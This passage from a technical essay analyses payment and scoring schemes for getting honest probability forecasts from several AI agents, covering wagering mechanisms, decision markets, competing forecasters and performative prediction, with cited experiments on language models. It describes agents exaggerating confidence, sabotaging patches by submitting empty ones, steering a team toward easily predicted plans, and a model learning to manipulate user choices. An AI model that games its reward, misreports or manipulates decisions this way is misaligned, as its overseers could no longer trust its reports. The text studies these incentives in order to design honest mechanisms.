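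Zhou and colleagues assume that each candidate is fixed before the agent reports. If agents know the payment rule while they are still writing their patches, both remedies can reward sabotage. With $\eta=1$, C expects a score of 0.76 from its real patch but would get exactly 1 by submitting an empty patch and reporting zero. Even A would gain by doing this, because with the credit and charge it expects 0.79 from the score and 0.10 from its slot, a total of 0.89, which is less than 1.

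Tan and colleagues found this problem in training rewards, and the same solution works here. The team can add a credit of at least $\eta$ for every audited patch that passes, whether or not the patch gets a slot, and reweight it like the other audited payments. Once the patch exists, the credit doesn't depend on the report, so honest reporting is still the agent's best strategy. An honest agent's expected payoff then never falls as its patch improves. C would expect 1.36 from its real patch and 1 from an empty one.

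## Weighting agents by wagers or past accuracy

The payments above charge agents for the influence of their reports. A coordinator can also weight each agent's probability in the combined forecast by something harder to produce than stated confidence, such as a record of accurate forecasts or a wager that the agent can lose. Whether this removes the motive to exaggerate depends on the formula used.

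### Multiplying weights by past success

Suppose the coordinator starts all agents with equal weights. After each test result, it multiplies an agent's weight by the probability that the agent gave to what happened, and then rescales the weights so that they add to one:

$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,r_i(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,r_j(y)},$$

where $r_i(y)$ is the probability that agent $i$ gave to the actual outcome $y$.

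This seems fair, and it works very well when agents are honest. It uses Bayes' rule to infer which agent has the right model of the patches. An appendix to *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, by Luo, Pennock and Wang, shows that the combined forecast's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the best of $K$ agents by at most $\ln K$. For three agents, that limit is about 1.1 in total, however many patches there are.

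This rule encourages agents to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose the combined forecast is 0.5, A's weight is too small to move it much, and A believes the patch has a 0.7 chance of passing. An honest report multiplies A's weight by $0.7/0.5=1.4$ if the patch passes and by $0.3/0.5=0.6$ if it fails, which averages 1.16. If A reports 1 instead, its weight doubles with probability 0.7 and otherwise falls to zero, which averages 1.4. An agent that wants a high expected weight should therefore claim certainty. The multiplier is proportional to the linear score, which creates the same incentive.

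Claiming certainty is risky because an agent whose weight reaches zero never regains it. An agent that maximized the expected logarithm of its weight would report honestly, because the logarithm of the multiplier applied to its weight is the logarithmic score minus a term that a small agent can't affect. The coordinator can't control whether an agent tries to maximize that or its expected weight.

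Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, proved that, ignoring the rescaling, honesty is optimal for agents that maximize expected weight exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. A common multiplier, 1 minus a small multiple of the agent's loss, meets this condition when the loss is squared error.

When agents are graded by absolute error, they round their reports to 0 or 1. Suppose one agent believes 0.49 and another believes 1. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the coordinator sees a tie, although the beliefs average about 0.75. In the worst case, a coordinator that uses this rule and picks the outcome with more weight behind it has four times the loss of the best agent's beliefs. If the agents are honest, the factor is about two. Roughgarden and Schrijvers reduced the factor of four to 3.41 with a multiplier based on the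 spherical score, but they proved that under absolute error no algorithm of the usual kind, truthful or not, can always bring its average loss down to the best agent's. They note that the polling site FiveThirtyEight graded pollsters mainly by absolute error when they wrote. If a team can choose how to grade its agents, squared error is the better option.

### A linear update

Rescaling matters because an agent's influence depends on its share of the total weight, so doubling every agent's weight leaves their influence unchanged. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that when agents care about their shares, even a multiplier based on squared error gives them a reason to misreport.

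Suppose A believes that a patch has an even chance of passing, while B and C both report 0. All three start with equal weights, and the coordinator multiplies each weight by 1 minus half the squared error before rescaling. If the patch passes, B and C lose half their weight, so whatever A keeps is a larger share of the total. A therefore gains by overstating the chance of passing, and its best report is about 0.53. With 99 other agents reporting 0, it would be about 0.66.

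Freeman and colleagues remove the distortion by comparing each agent's loss $\ell_i$ with the weighted average loss of all the agents:

$$w_i'=w_i\Big[1-\eta\Big(\ell_i-\sum_j w_j\ell_j\Big)\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is now a step size of at most one half. The gains and losses cancel, so the new weights add to one without any rescaling. Agent $i$'s own loss enters the new weight with the coefficient $-\eta w_i(1-w_i)$, which is the same whether the patch passes or fails. The agent therefore gets the highest expected weight by minimizing its expected loss, and under squared error it does that by reporting its belief.

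For example, suppose A, B and C report 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the patch passes. Their squared errors are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49, which average 0.26. With $\eta=0.5$, the weights change from one third each to 0.370, 0.335 and 0.295.

The update also comes with a bound on regret, the amount by which the coordinator's total loss exceeds that of the best single agent in hindsight. The proof uses the fact that the best agent's weight can't exceed 1. That weight is $1/K$ times a product of factors $1-\eta L_t$, where $L_t$ is the agent's loss in round $t$ minus the weighted average. Taking logarithms and using $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ for $x\le\tfrac12$ gives, over $T$ rounds,

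$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\eta T.$$

The best step size is $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$, which gives a bound of $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$. With three agents and 1,000 patches, the bound is 66, or 0.066 per patch on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting this guarantee requires a step size of only 0.033, so the coordinator learns slowly. A's good forecast in the example would raise its weight from 0.333 to 0.336.

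If the agents were sure to be honest, the coordinator could do better with a multiplicative rule called Hedge, which multiplies weights by $e^{-\eta\ell_i}$ and can keep regret under squared error to a multiple of $\ln K$, however many rounds there are. Freeman and colleagues compared the rules on forecasts of American football games from a FiveThirtyEight contest, with 267 games per season. Hedge did best, and the linear update did almost exactly as well as the ordinary multiplicative rule, which multiplies weights by $1-\eta\ell_i$. All the rules received the same recorded forecasts, so the comparison doesn't include the harm from any misreporting that the multiplicative rules might cause.

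The proof of honesty covers an agent that cares only about its weight in the next round. Freeman and colleagues found a case in which an agent that looks two rounds ahead gains by reporting 0.699 instead of 0.7, but the gain is negligible. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes a later result for agents that care about all future rounds. Under Follow the Regularized Leader with an entropy penalty, which amounts to Hedge, an agent never benefits from moving its report away from its belief by more than an amount on the order of $1/\sqrt T$. A multiplicative rule with a small step and a proper loss therefore also keeps reports nearly honest, and the exaggeration in the first example comes from combining an improper score with a large step.

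All of this is much harder with limited feedback. If the coordinator consults only one agent per patch, it has to choose agents at random some of the time and reweight the losses it sees, as in the audits. Freeman and colleagues' regret bound then becomes $2(4T)^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$. For three agents and 1,000 patches, this is about 750 out of a possible 1,000, which is almost no guarantee. With a million patches, it falls to 0.075 per patch. The algorithm did much better than this on the football data, but *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) reports that its worst-case regret grows as $T^{2/3}$ however it is tuned.

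### Giving all the work to the best forecaster

A team may prefer to run a trial, rank the agents by their scores, and give all later work to the winner. A proper score no longer keeps the agents honest in such a contest. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Agent A believes that a patch has a 0.8 chance of passing, agent B believes 0.9, and both report honestly. A gets the better score only if the patch fails, so it expects to win with probability 0.2. If A instead reports 0.95, it wins whenever the patch passes, which it expects with probability 0.8.

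People do play contests this way. In 2017 Andrew Landgraf won a college basketball forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He explained afterwards that he had modeled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

No fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly better than every alternative. With finitely many agents and outcomes, such a rule can respond in only finitely many ways, while an agent has infinitely many possible reports, so some changes to a report can't affect its chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a lottery in which agent $i$ wins with probability

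$$\frac1n+\frac1n\Big(S_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}S_j\Big),$$

where $S_i$ is its quadratic score and $n$ the number of agents. These chances always add to one. An agent's own score enters with a fixed coefficient, so the agent maximizes its chance of winning by reporting its belief. Dividing each score by the total would also produce valid chances, but it would bring back the distortion from rescaled weights. In the example, A wins with probability 0.505 if it reports 0.8 and 0.494 if it reports 0.95. As with payment in lottery tickets, an agent's attitude to risk doesn't matter.

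These numbers also show that after one patch the lottery is hardly better than a coin toss at finding the better forecaster. We can fix this by holding a separate lottery for every patch and choosing the agent that wins most often. As the number of patches grows, the chance of choosing the most accurate agent approaches 1. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that the number of events needed grows in proportion to the number of forecasters, whereas the earlier proof required it to grow with the square of that number. Honesty is optimal in the repeated version only if learning about one event wouldn't change an agent's beliefs about the others. Patches to the same module could easily violate this condition, because one failed test may reveal a fault that affects them all.

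One argument for leaving contests alone comes from a 2013 result by Lichtendahl and others, which Witkowski and colleagues cite. Under one model of public and private information, a simple average of contest forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Exaggeration presumably helps for the same reason as in the earlier example of two independent checks. Witkowski and colleagues answer that better aggregation rules consistently beat the simple average and can make use of honest reports.

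### Wagers as weights

A track record can't reflect the evidence an agent has about a particular patch. If agents can choose how much to wager on each report, an agent with such evidence can wager more on that patch, and the coordinator can use the wagers as weights.

Lambert and colleagues proposed the standard scheme in 2008, and Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), restate it. Each agent submits a report and a wager $w_i$. After the outcome, its net payoff is its wager times the difference between its score and the wager-weighted average score:

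$$w_i\Big(s_i-\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}\Big).$$

The table shows this calculation using the quadratic score, with agent A wagering 2 and agents B and C wagering 1 each. The weighted average score is 0.8325 if the patch passes and 0.4825 if it fails.

| Agent | Wager | Report | Score if the patch passes | Payoff if it passes | Score if it fails | Payoff if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
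| A | 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | +0.3150 | 0.19 | −0.5850 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | +0.0075 | 0.64 | +0.1575 |
| C | 1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.3225 | 0.91 | +0.4275 |

The combined forecast is $(2\times0.9+0.6+0.3)/4=0.675$. Each payoff column adds to zero, so the team doesn't need to fund the scheme. If A believes the probability is 0.9, it expects to gain 0.225 from an honest report and 0.215 from reporting 1. The linear weight update is this scheme with the current weights as wagers and the payoffs scaled down by $\eta$.

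Lambert and colleagues also proved that an agent can't gain by splitting its wager among several identities. This matters when agents are programs, because an operator can easily run ten copies of a model. Majority voting would give those copies ten votes, but this scheme gives them no more weight than one agent with the same total wager. No other one-shot wagering scheme has this property and also meets a few other conditions, including balanced payments, honesty and willingness to take part.

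The scheme has several weaknesses as a source of weights, one of which is that agents risk little. In the table, A wagered 2 and lost only 0.585 when it was badly wrong. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018) note in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* that participants lose only a very small fraction of their wagers even in the worst case. They propose giving each agent lottery tickets in proportion to what it would have received under the original scheme, with the winning ticket taking the whole pot. If the patch passes, A would win all 4 units with probability $2.315/4$, or 58 percent. This keeps the expected payoffs the same but puts every agent's full wager at risk.

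An agent can also profit without knowing anything about the patch. Suppose A reports 0.9 and B reports 0.3, with equal wagers of 1, and C can predict these reports. If C wagers 1 and reports 0.6, it scores 0.84 on a pass, while the others average 0.75, and 0.64 on a failure, while they average 0.55. C gains 0.06 either way. Chen, Devanur and colleagues call this arbitrage and designed schemes that remove it. One such scheme, for the quadratic score, compares C with a single forecast pooled from the others. The pooled forecast here is 0.6, so C earns nothing by reporting 0.6.

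The guarantee of honesty also assumes that an agent wouldn't change its belief on learning what the others did. To see why this matters, note that an agent's payoff equals its advantage over the other agents' average score, multiplied by

$$\frac{w_i W_{-i}}{w_i+W_{-i}},$$

where $W_{-i}$ is the others' total wager. Suppose A wagers 1, and the others wager 3 in total when they have evidence that the patch works and 1 when they have evidence that it doesn't. If their evidence is reliable, this factor is 0.75 when the patch passes and 0.5 when it fails. A's score counts for more on a pass, so with a belief of 0.7 its best report is $0.525/(0.525+0.15)$, or about 0.78. Luo and colleagues point out that this bias shrinks in proportion to the number of agents, but a bug-fixing team may have only three.

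The same factor always increases with $w_i$, which explains why the wagers carry so little information. An agent that expects any advantage, even 0.01, does best to wager as much as the rules allow, and an agent that expects a disadvantage should wager nothing. A coordinator that wants to use wagers as weights therefore can't tell from them whether an agent has decisive evidence or a slight edge. Lambert and colleagues took the wagers as given, so this problem did not arise in their analysis.

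### Making the best wager proportional to the advantage

Luo and colleagues change the payoff to

$$w_i\,(s_i-b_{-i}-c\,w_i),$$

where $b_{-i}$ is now a baseline computed only from the other agents' reports and wagers, and $c$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The last term is a tax that grows with the square of the wager.

An agent's report affects this payoff only through $s_i$. An agent with a positive wager therefore maximizes its expected payoff by maximizing its expected score, and under a strictly proper score it does that only by reporting its belief. This holds whatever the others wager and however their beliefs relate to its own, because no factor outside the bracket depends on the other agents.

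To find the best wager, let $\alpha$ be the agent's expected advantage, $\mathbb{E}[s_i-b_{-i}]$. The expected payoff is $\alpha w_i-c\,w_i^2$. Its slope is $\alpha-2c\,w_i$, which reaches zero at

$$w_i^*=\frac{\alpha}{2c}.$$

If $\alpha$ is negative, the agent's best wager is zero and it drops out of the combined forecast. An agent with twice the expected advantage should wager twice as much, so the weights reflect each agent's expected advantage, as the coordinator wanted. When $\alpha$ is positive, the agent's expected payoff at the best wager is $\alpha^2/(4c)$, so an agent that wagers optimally never expects to lose by taking part.

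How well an agent expects to score against others depends on how much it thinks they know. Suppose C knows nothing about a patch and reports 0.5, while A has run a reliable diagnostic and reports 0.9 or 0.1. If C understands this, it expects to score 0.75 against A's 0.91 and wagers nothing. If C instead treats A's report as noise, it believes 0.5 is right and expects to outscore A by 0.16. Any agent that ignores what others may know will expect to beat everyone who disagrees with it. By the theorem, it would still report honestly, but it would get too much weight.

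The tax doesn't deter an agent that values influence for its own sake, either. Wagering $d$ more than the best amount costs only $c\,d^2$, the same weak, quadratic penalty that failed to prevent inflated reports near a cutoff. If each unit of wager brings an outside benefit of $v$, the best wager becomes $(\alpha+v)/(2c)$. With $c=\tfrac12$ and $v=0.05$, even an agent with no advantage wagers 0.05. The coordinator would have to estimate this benefit and take it back, as it does with a slot.

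Luo and colleagues offer two baselines: the wager-weighted average of the others' scores, and the score of the others' wager-weighted average forecast. The average-score baseline allows arbitrage. In the example with reports of 0.9 and 0.3, an uninformed C could still report 0.6 and gain from a small wager whatever happened. The pooled-forecast baseline prevents this but gives up a property called normality, under which an agent never expects to gain when a rival's forecast improves. Suppose A believes 0.5, B reports 1 with a wager of 1, and C reports 0 with a wager of 2. B and C's pooled forecast is 0.33, and A's expected advantage over it is 0.028. If B changes its report to 0.5, which A considers exactly right, the pooled forecast moves to 0.17 and A's expected advantage rises to 0.111, because B's original report had been offsetting C's error.

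With either baseline, the payoffs no longer add to zero, and the team may have to make up a shortfall. For scores between 0 and 1, the shortfall on one question is at most $1/(4c)$, however many agents take part and however much they wager. With $c=\tfrac12$, the team can lose at most 0.5 on a patch. Raising $c$ lowers this limit and shrinks all the best wagers in the same proportion, so in theory the weights stay the same, but the agents have less to gain from getting their wagers right.

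### Experiments with learned wagers

Luo and colleagues tested the scheme with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them specialized in medicine. They took each model's forecast from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. They kept the models frozen and used past payoffs to train a small added network, which set each model's wager based on that model's internal state.

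The table compares the accuracy of the combined answers, in percent. The wagers use the average-score baseline. Confidence weighting gives more weight to models whose probabilities are more concentrated on one answer. The central network can access the internal states of all the models, which a coordinator of independent agents normally couldn't.

| Test | Best single model | Plain average | Confidence weighting | Learned wagers | Central network |
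|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA, four copies of one model, one of which sees the relevant abstract | 87.6 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| MedMCQA, four different models | 79.8 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU, four different models | 87.2 | 85.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.1 |
| ARC-Challenge, wagers trained on MMLU | 90.4 | 87.4 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.4 |

On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, weighting by wagers was nearly as accurate as the one copy that had read the abstract. On MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams, it was more accurate than each individual model, while confidence weighting did worse than a plain average. On the general-knowledge questions of MMLU and the science questions of ARC-Challenge, always using the team's strongest model would have been slightly better. The combined probabilities were also less well calibrated than the central network's, with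 a calibration error of 0.076 compared with 0.022 on MedMCQA.

The most informative test used BayesX, a synthetic dataset in which the right probability is 0.1 or 0.9 without evidence and often moves toward one half with it, so a well-informed forecaster is often less sure than an uninformed one. Only one copy of a model saw the evidence. With four copies, the confidence-weighted forecast was 44 percentage points away from the correct probability on average, compared with 33 points for the plain average, because it gave more weight to the copies that had not seen the evidence. Weighting by wagers reduced the distance to 8.7 points.

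But this advantage shrank as the number of copies grew. With 12 copies, the forecast based on wagers was off by 24 points, while the central network's was off by 7.9. The informed copy always wagered the most, so the error must have come from the combined wagers of the 11 uninformed copies.

The training method probably explains this. The network learned to predict the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which can't be negative. Suppose a model's advantage is 0.2 on half of all questions and −0.2 on the other half, and it can't tell which is which. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should wager nothing. But with $c=\tfrac12$, the best wagers in hindsight are 0.2 and 0, and the network learns their average, 0.1. Luo and colleagues remark that their training objective encourages continued participation. The payoffs fit this explanation too. A model that wagered nothing would have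 broken even, but two of the four models lost on average on MedMCQA, and all four did on MMLU, although two of the MMLU losses were within the margin of error.

Luo and colleagues calibrated all four models by rescaling their probabilities before combining them, which raised accuracy on PubMedQA with one informed model from 82.1 to 86.2 percent. Calibrating only Gemma-2-9B roughly halved its losses on MedMCQA, so an operator paid by this scheme would have a reason to calibrate its model.

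These experiments tested whether a small network can learn when its model has an advantage, and the networks learned this well enough to beat confidence weighting on all of these datasets. The experiments did not test whether models report honestly under strategic pressure, because the forecasts came straight from frozen models, which could not choose what to report. By the theorem, a model that chose its reports only to maximize its payoff would have had no reason to exaggerate.

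### Bets in a fictional currency

An operator who can only prompt a model can't add a network to it, but can ask it to bet. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) ran a pilot in which three language models predicted whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 mathematics and logic questions. In the control condition, they only answered yes or no. In the betting condition, they started with 1,000,000 "LLMCoin" and bet between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, with instructions to maximize their final balance. Each condition had nine runs and 5,400 predictions.

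Betting raised accuracy from 79.1 to 81.5 percent, which could be chance ($p=0.089$). The size of the bets was more informative:

| Bet, in LLMCoin | Number of bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The payoffs don't explain why the models scaled their bets this way. At even odds, the expected gain is proportional to the bet. A model that maximized its expected balance in a round would have bet 100,000 on each of its surest predictions until it ran out of coins, and almost nothing on the rest. The models spread their coins much more evenly, perhaps because they imitated cautious human bettors. A coordinator could use such bets as weights as long as the models keep betting this way, but the rule gives them no reason to.

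Part of the pattern may also come from timing. Average balances grew from 1 million to 6.7 million over the four rounds, so the models could place larger bets later. Their accuracy rose over the same rounds, from 75.3 to 87.2 percent, because they saw the results after each one. Large bets would therefore have been right more often even if the models had sized their bets at random within each round. The control group gave no probabilities, so the pilot can't show whether a bet reveals more than asking a model how sure it is.

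## Scoring when the combined forecast changes what happens

A proper score makes honest reporting an agent's best strategy only if the report affects neither the outcome nor whether the team observes that outcome. Forecasts that nobody acts on meet this condition, but a team usually collects forecasts to act on them.

### When the team sees only the chosen option

Suppose the team can carry out only one of two repair plans, a rewrite of the faulty module or a quick workaround. Agent A believes the rewrite has a 0.6 probability of fixing the bug and the workaround has a 0.05 probability. The team chooses the plan with the higher forecast and penalizes A by the squared error of A's forecast for that plan.

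An honest forecast with belief $q$ has an expected squared error of $q(1-q)$. If A reports both beliefs honestly, the team picks the rewrite and A expects a loss of 0.24. If A reports 0.04 for the rewrite, the team picks the workaround and A expects a loss of 0.0475. The lie lowers A's expected loss because the workaround's failure is easy to predict and nobody learns how the rewrite would have gone. A has no outside interest in either plan, so compensating it for a selection benefit wouldn't help.

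Switching to the logarithmic score wouldn't help either, because it is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" makes no difference. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) restates a 2010 theorem by Othman and Sandholm about a single agent advising someone who always takes the option with the best forecast. In that setting, no symmetric score guarantees both that the best option is chosen and that the agent strictly prefers to report honestly on it.

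Economists met the same problem in decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999. A decision market runs one prediction market for each option and cancels the markets for the options not taken. Experts take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the amount by which its forecast outscores the previous one. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert agrees about wind but gives solar only 1/3. If the expert reports this truthfully, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If it reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for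 correcting the solar forecast. The expert steers the company toward the option that the market had misjudged, whether or not that option is predictable.

### Trying every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty about every option strictly best only if every option has some chance of being tried. If the team never tries the workaround, two agents that disagree only about the workaround expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can make each agent's honest report its uniquely best one. There are exceptions with a single expert, but they are too rare to be useful.

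Besides choosing the plan at random, the team has to divide each score by its probability of choosing that plan, as it does with random audits. The table shows A's expected loss under three arrangements.

| How the team chooses and scores | A reports honestly | A reports 0.04 for the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher forecast | 0.240 | 0.048 |
| Takes it 90 percent of the time | 0.221 | 0.098 |
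| Same, with the loss divided by the chosen plan's probability | 0.288 | 0.601 |

In the last row, A expects the same loss as if the team carried out both plans and scored both forecasts. So A can't escape the penalty for misreporting its forecast for the rewrite by making the team less likely to choose the rewrite.

An audit requires only a test run, but here the team must sometimes carry out a plan that it expects to fail. In the example, this lowers its chance of fixing the bug from 0.6 to 0.545. The team can try the worse plan less often, but the scores on those rare occasions then become very large. Hudson objects that people can't credibly commit to taking a terrible option at random, and that very small probabilities require very large amounts of training data. Chen and colleagues point out that the team can at least wait for the final forecast before setting the probability of choosing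 each plan, as long as the agents trust that every plan will have some chance of being chosen.

When the options are finished patches, the team can run the hidden tests on all of them. For plans that take too many resources to carry out more than one, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists proxy outcomes as one known fix. For instance, the team might build a small prototype of each plan and score the agents on whether the prototypes work. This elicits honest forecasts about the prototypes, but those forecasts are useful only if the prototypes resemble the finished work.

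### Paying the agent for success

The team can avoid randomizing if it needs only a recommendation and a forecast for the recommended plan. In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer make an expert honest about both by using payments that give the expert a stake in the result.

Damani and colleagues' training reward, correctness minus squared error, provides such a stake when a plan either works or fails. An honest agent expects $q^2$ from it, which is 0.36 for the rewrite and 0.0025 for the workaround, so A recommends the rewrite and reports 0.6. Othman and Sandholm's theorem doesn't apply, because this reward treats success and failure differently.

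With more than two possible outcomes, payments of this kind reveal the expected value of the recommended plan but not the rest of the forecast. Suppose the team also wants to know which of several harmless side effects a plan will have. Rewarding A for predicting them would favor plans with predictable side effects, and could lead A to recommend a slightly worse plan. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that the team can avoid this if it knows that the expected values of any two plans always differ by more than $\Delta$. It can then add a strictly proper score that ranges from 0 to $\Delta$, because A would gain less from easier predictions than it would lose by recommending a worse plan.

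Hudson's main objection to paying for results is that the team has to put a value on every outcome. If the payment depends only on whether the tests pass, A would ignore the possibility that a rewrite passes them but makes the software slower. Chen and colleagues note that their version works only with a single expert, and they leave open how several experts should share the credit.

### Making two forecasters compete

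Hudson keeps a symmetric score but uses at least two forecasters. After the team carries out a plan, each earns its own score minus the other's:

$$U_A=S(r_A,y)-S(r_B,y).$$

If A steers the team toward a predictable plan, B's forecast becomes easier too, and the advantage cancels out.

The method also requires a suitable rule for choosing a plan. In Hudson's main version, the team rates each plan by the more favorable of its two forecasts and picks the plan with the highest rating. Suppose A and B both know that the true probabilities are 0.6 for the rewrite and 0.05 for the workaround. If both report 0.04 for the rewrite, the team picks the workaround and each expects a net score of zero. But if A reports 0.6 for the rewrite instead, the team picks the rewrite and A expects to beat B by $0.56^2$, or about 0.31. If B instead reports 0.7 for the workaround, the team picks the workaround, and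 A can report 0.05 and expect to beat B by about 0.42. Whenever one agent's lie leads to a worse choice, the other can raise its expected score by telling the truth.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the team takes the best option and both agents report honestly on that option. An agent never gains by lying about the other options, but it may not lose either. The team can make honesty strictly best for more options by choosing at random among those it finds acceptable, without risking a disastrous one. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scheme with the basic guarantee must be zero-sum.

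These proofs assume that all the agents know the true probabilities. If B is mistaken, A may prefer the plan on which B is most wrong. Suppose B reports 0.35 for the rewrite and 0.40 for the workaround, and A can predict this. If A reports honestly, the team picks the rewrite and A expects to beat B by $0.25^2=0.0625$. If A reports 0.30 for the rewrite, the team picks the workaround and A expects to beat B by $0.35^2=0.1225$. This is the same problem as in the solar and wind example, and A, B and C could easily run into it because they hold different evidence.

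Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user mostly chose the actions with the best forecasts. The training updates included the effect of each forecast on the user's choice, to make manipulation as easy to learn as possible. Without competition, the model became very accurate about the chosen actions, but its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results improved throughout.

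In a second experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from that model removed the manipulation faster and more fully than taking away the incentive did. Hudson made the predictions differ by randomly switching off parts of the network. The result is some evidence that small disagreements do no harm, but the experiment didn't test agents that know where their rivals are mistaken.

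*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses competition to decide what a forecast should cover. In its coding experiments, a language model proposes tests to help a weaker judge choose between two programs, and a second agent may add tests. The first agent scores higher for a shorter list, but loses four points if the added tests change the judge's decision, which is more than it can gain by keeping the list short. In equilibrium, the first agent gives the shortest list for which no additional tests would change the decision. Hudson and colleagues prove that no score for a single agent can achieve this in general, because the judge can't tell whether a list is short because nothing else matters or because it leaves out something important.

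Hudson and colleagues described the game to Claude Opus 5 and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge from the tests without seeing the programs. A plain request for tests produced nearly 14 on average. Insisting on brevity cut the average to just under two but made the judge less accurate. Prompts that described the game led to shorter lists and better decisions than the ordinary prompts. No second agent replied, so the model was responding only to a description of the incentive. They also trained eight open models on a version of the reward. Six learned to give fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one of the eight. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gave many more tests than before.

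These experiments measured whether the judge got the information it needed. The agents didn't report probabilities, so the evidence that competition keeps probability reports honest still comes from the toy environment.

### Forecasts that help to bring about the event

A forecast can also change the probability of the event it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that it can make a forecast wrong or self-fulfilling.

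Suppose an agent forecasts whether a patch will be ready for Friday's release, and the coordinator sends more reviewers to patches with higher forecasts. After a report of $r$, the patch is ready with probability

$$f(r)=0.2+0.6r.$$

Only a report of 0.5 is self-consistent, meaning that it equals the probability it brings about. But the expected squared error is

$$f(r)\big(1-f(r)\big)+\big(f(r)-r\big)^2=0.2+0.2\,r(1-r),$$

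which is 0.25 at $r=0.5$ and 0.20 at 0 and 1. The only honest report is therefore the worst one for the agent. If it reports 1, the true probability is 0.8, and being wrong by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected loss. In return, the event becomes more predictable, which saves 0.09.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work out how large such errors can be. With the convex curve $G$ from which every proper score comes, the agent's expected score is $G(r)+G'(r)(f(r)-r)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

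$$r-f(r)=f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}.$$

For the quadratic score, the right side is $f'(r)(r-\tfrac12)$, so the error is never more than half the forecast's influence. If the best report is 0 or 1, the error can be smaller than the formula gives. Even weak influence causes some distortion. For example, if $f(r)=0.56+0.2r$, the self-consistent forecast is 0.7, but the agent maximizes its expected score by reporting 0.767, which makes the true probability 0.713.

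A designer can shrink the error by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with its curvature. With $G(r)=e^{Kr}$ the ratio is $1/K$, so for an influence of 0.6, $K=30$ keeps the error below 0.02. However, a small misreport then lowers the agent's expected score about 150 times as much near 2/3 as near 1/2, so a model trained on this score might learn little about forecasts near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalty for a small misreport varies exponentially under every score with this kind of accuracy. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

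They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under the quadratic score. The distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart.

Their preferred remedies keep the forecaster from considering its own influence. One is to train it repeatedly on batches of recorded outcomes, treating each batch as fixed. If the agent in the reviewer example starts by reporting 0, 20 percent of patches are ready, so it learns to report 0.2. After the next batch it learns to report 0.32, then 0.392, and its reports approach 0.5.

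Dividing the influence among many forecasters also helps. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a prediction market ends up close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little weight. Suppose three agents forecast Friday's patch and the coordinator acts on their average. Each agent's influence is then 0.2 instead of 0.6. If the other two report 0.5, the third expects a loss of $0.25+0.6(r-\tfrac12)^2$ and does best by reporting 0.5. This protection disappears if the agents change their reports together. A designer who trains whole teams and keeps those with the lowest average loss would select teams whose members all report 0 or all report 1.

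Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Suppose the coordinator sends a reviewer only when the forecast is below 0.5, and the patch is ready with probability 0.9 with a reviewer and 0.3 without one. Every forecast below 0.5 is too low, and every other forecast is too high. Boeken and colleagues recommend asking for both conditional probabilities. The answers 0.9 and 0.3 are correct whatever the coordinator does, provided the forecast affects the patch only through the reviewer. But the team again sees the result of only one option, so it also needs one of the fixes for that problem.

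Boeken and colleagues also propose a penalty that doesn't reward predictability. It requires at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast under the same conditions. If the forecast is $r$ and a share $\hat p$ of $n$ outcomes are successes, the penalty is

$$(\hat p-r)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

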